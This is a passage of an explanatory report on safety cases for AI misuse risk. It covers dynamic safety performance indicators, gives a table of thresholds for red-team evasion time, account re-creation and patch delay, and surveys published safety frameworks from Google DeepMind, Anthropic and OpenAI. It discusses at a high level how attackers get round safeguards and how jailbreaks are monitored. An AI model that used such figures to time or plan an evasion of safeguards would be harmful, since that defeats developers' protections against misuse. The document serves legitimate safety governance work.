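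*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Carlan et al., 2024) proposes a way to notice when a safety case needs revision. It borrows safety performance indicators from the self-driving car industry. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim, and the claim needs review if the measurement passes a set threshold. Software monitors the indicators and checks whether the argument still matches the current system, and people decide how to revise it. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks.

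The same idea could work for the invented misuse case.

| Claim | Indicator | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion takes long enough to keep the risk under the limit | Hours that red-teamers need | below 50 |
| Bans slow attackers down | Hours needed to open a new account | below 10 |
| The developer fixes leaks in time | Days from a leak to a tested fix | above 30 |
| The tests cover the system in use | Model or classifier versions without a red-team test | any |

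The first value follows from the limit, because the estimate reaches $50 million when evasion takes 49.5 hours. With the value derived this way, staff know which fall in evasion time matters and don't have to argue about it during an incident. Indicators can't correct a faulty argument, though, and Carlan and colleagues stress that the original argument still has to be right. If the safety case overlooks a path to harm, nobody will have chosen an indicator for it.

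### What developers had published by October 2026

No developer seems to have published a safety case with a numerical uplift model and a response time derived from it, though a company could be using one internally. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a plan to justify releases with misuse safety cases. In one type, the developer would argue that the model lacks the necessary capability, and in another, that specific measures keep the risk tolerably low.

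Anthropic has published the closest equivalents. Its 2025 report lists the most likely paths to harm, red-team evidence and response times, but its standard is that the safeguards put "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all its models, and the company expects to publish a new one every three to six months. The report rates the risk that small groups use its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also continuously monitors for new universal jailbreaks, which resembles the misuse safety case, although it does not calculate annual harm.

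OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly states that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the biological, chemical and cyber risks of models it rates as highly capable. Describing risk in words avoids false precision, but outsiders can't tell how far evasion time would have to fall before either company changed its rating or restricted access. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on older safety-critical industries to argue that AI developers need to maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. To do so, a developer could state in advance the evasion time at which it would act and how soon it would have a tested fix. It wouldn't need to publish a figure for expected deaths or damage.
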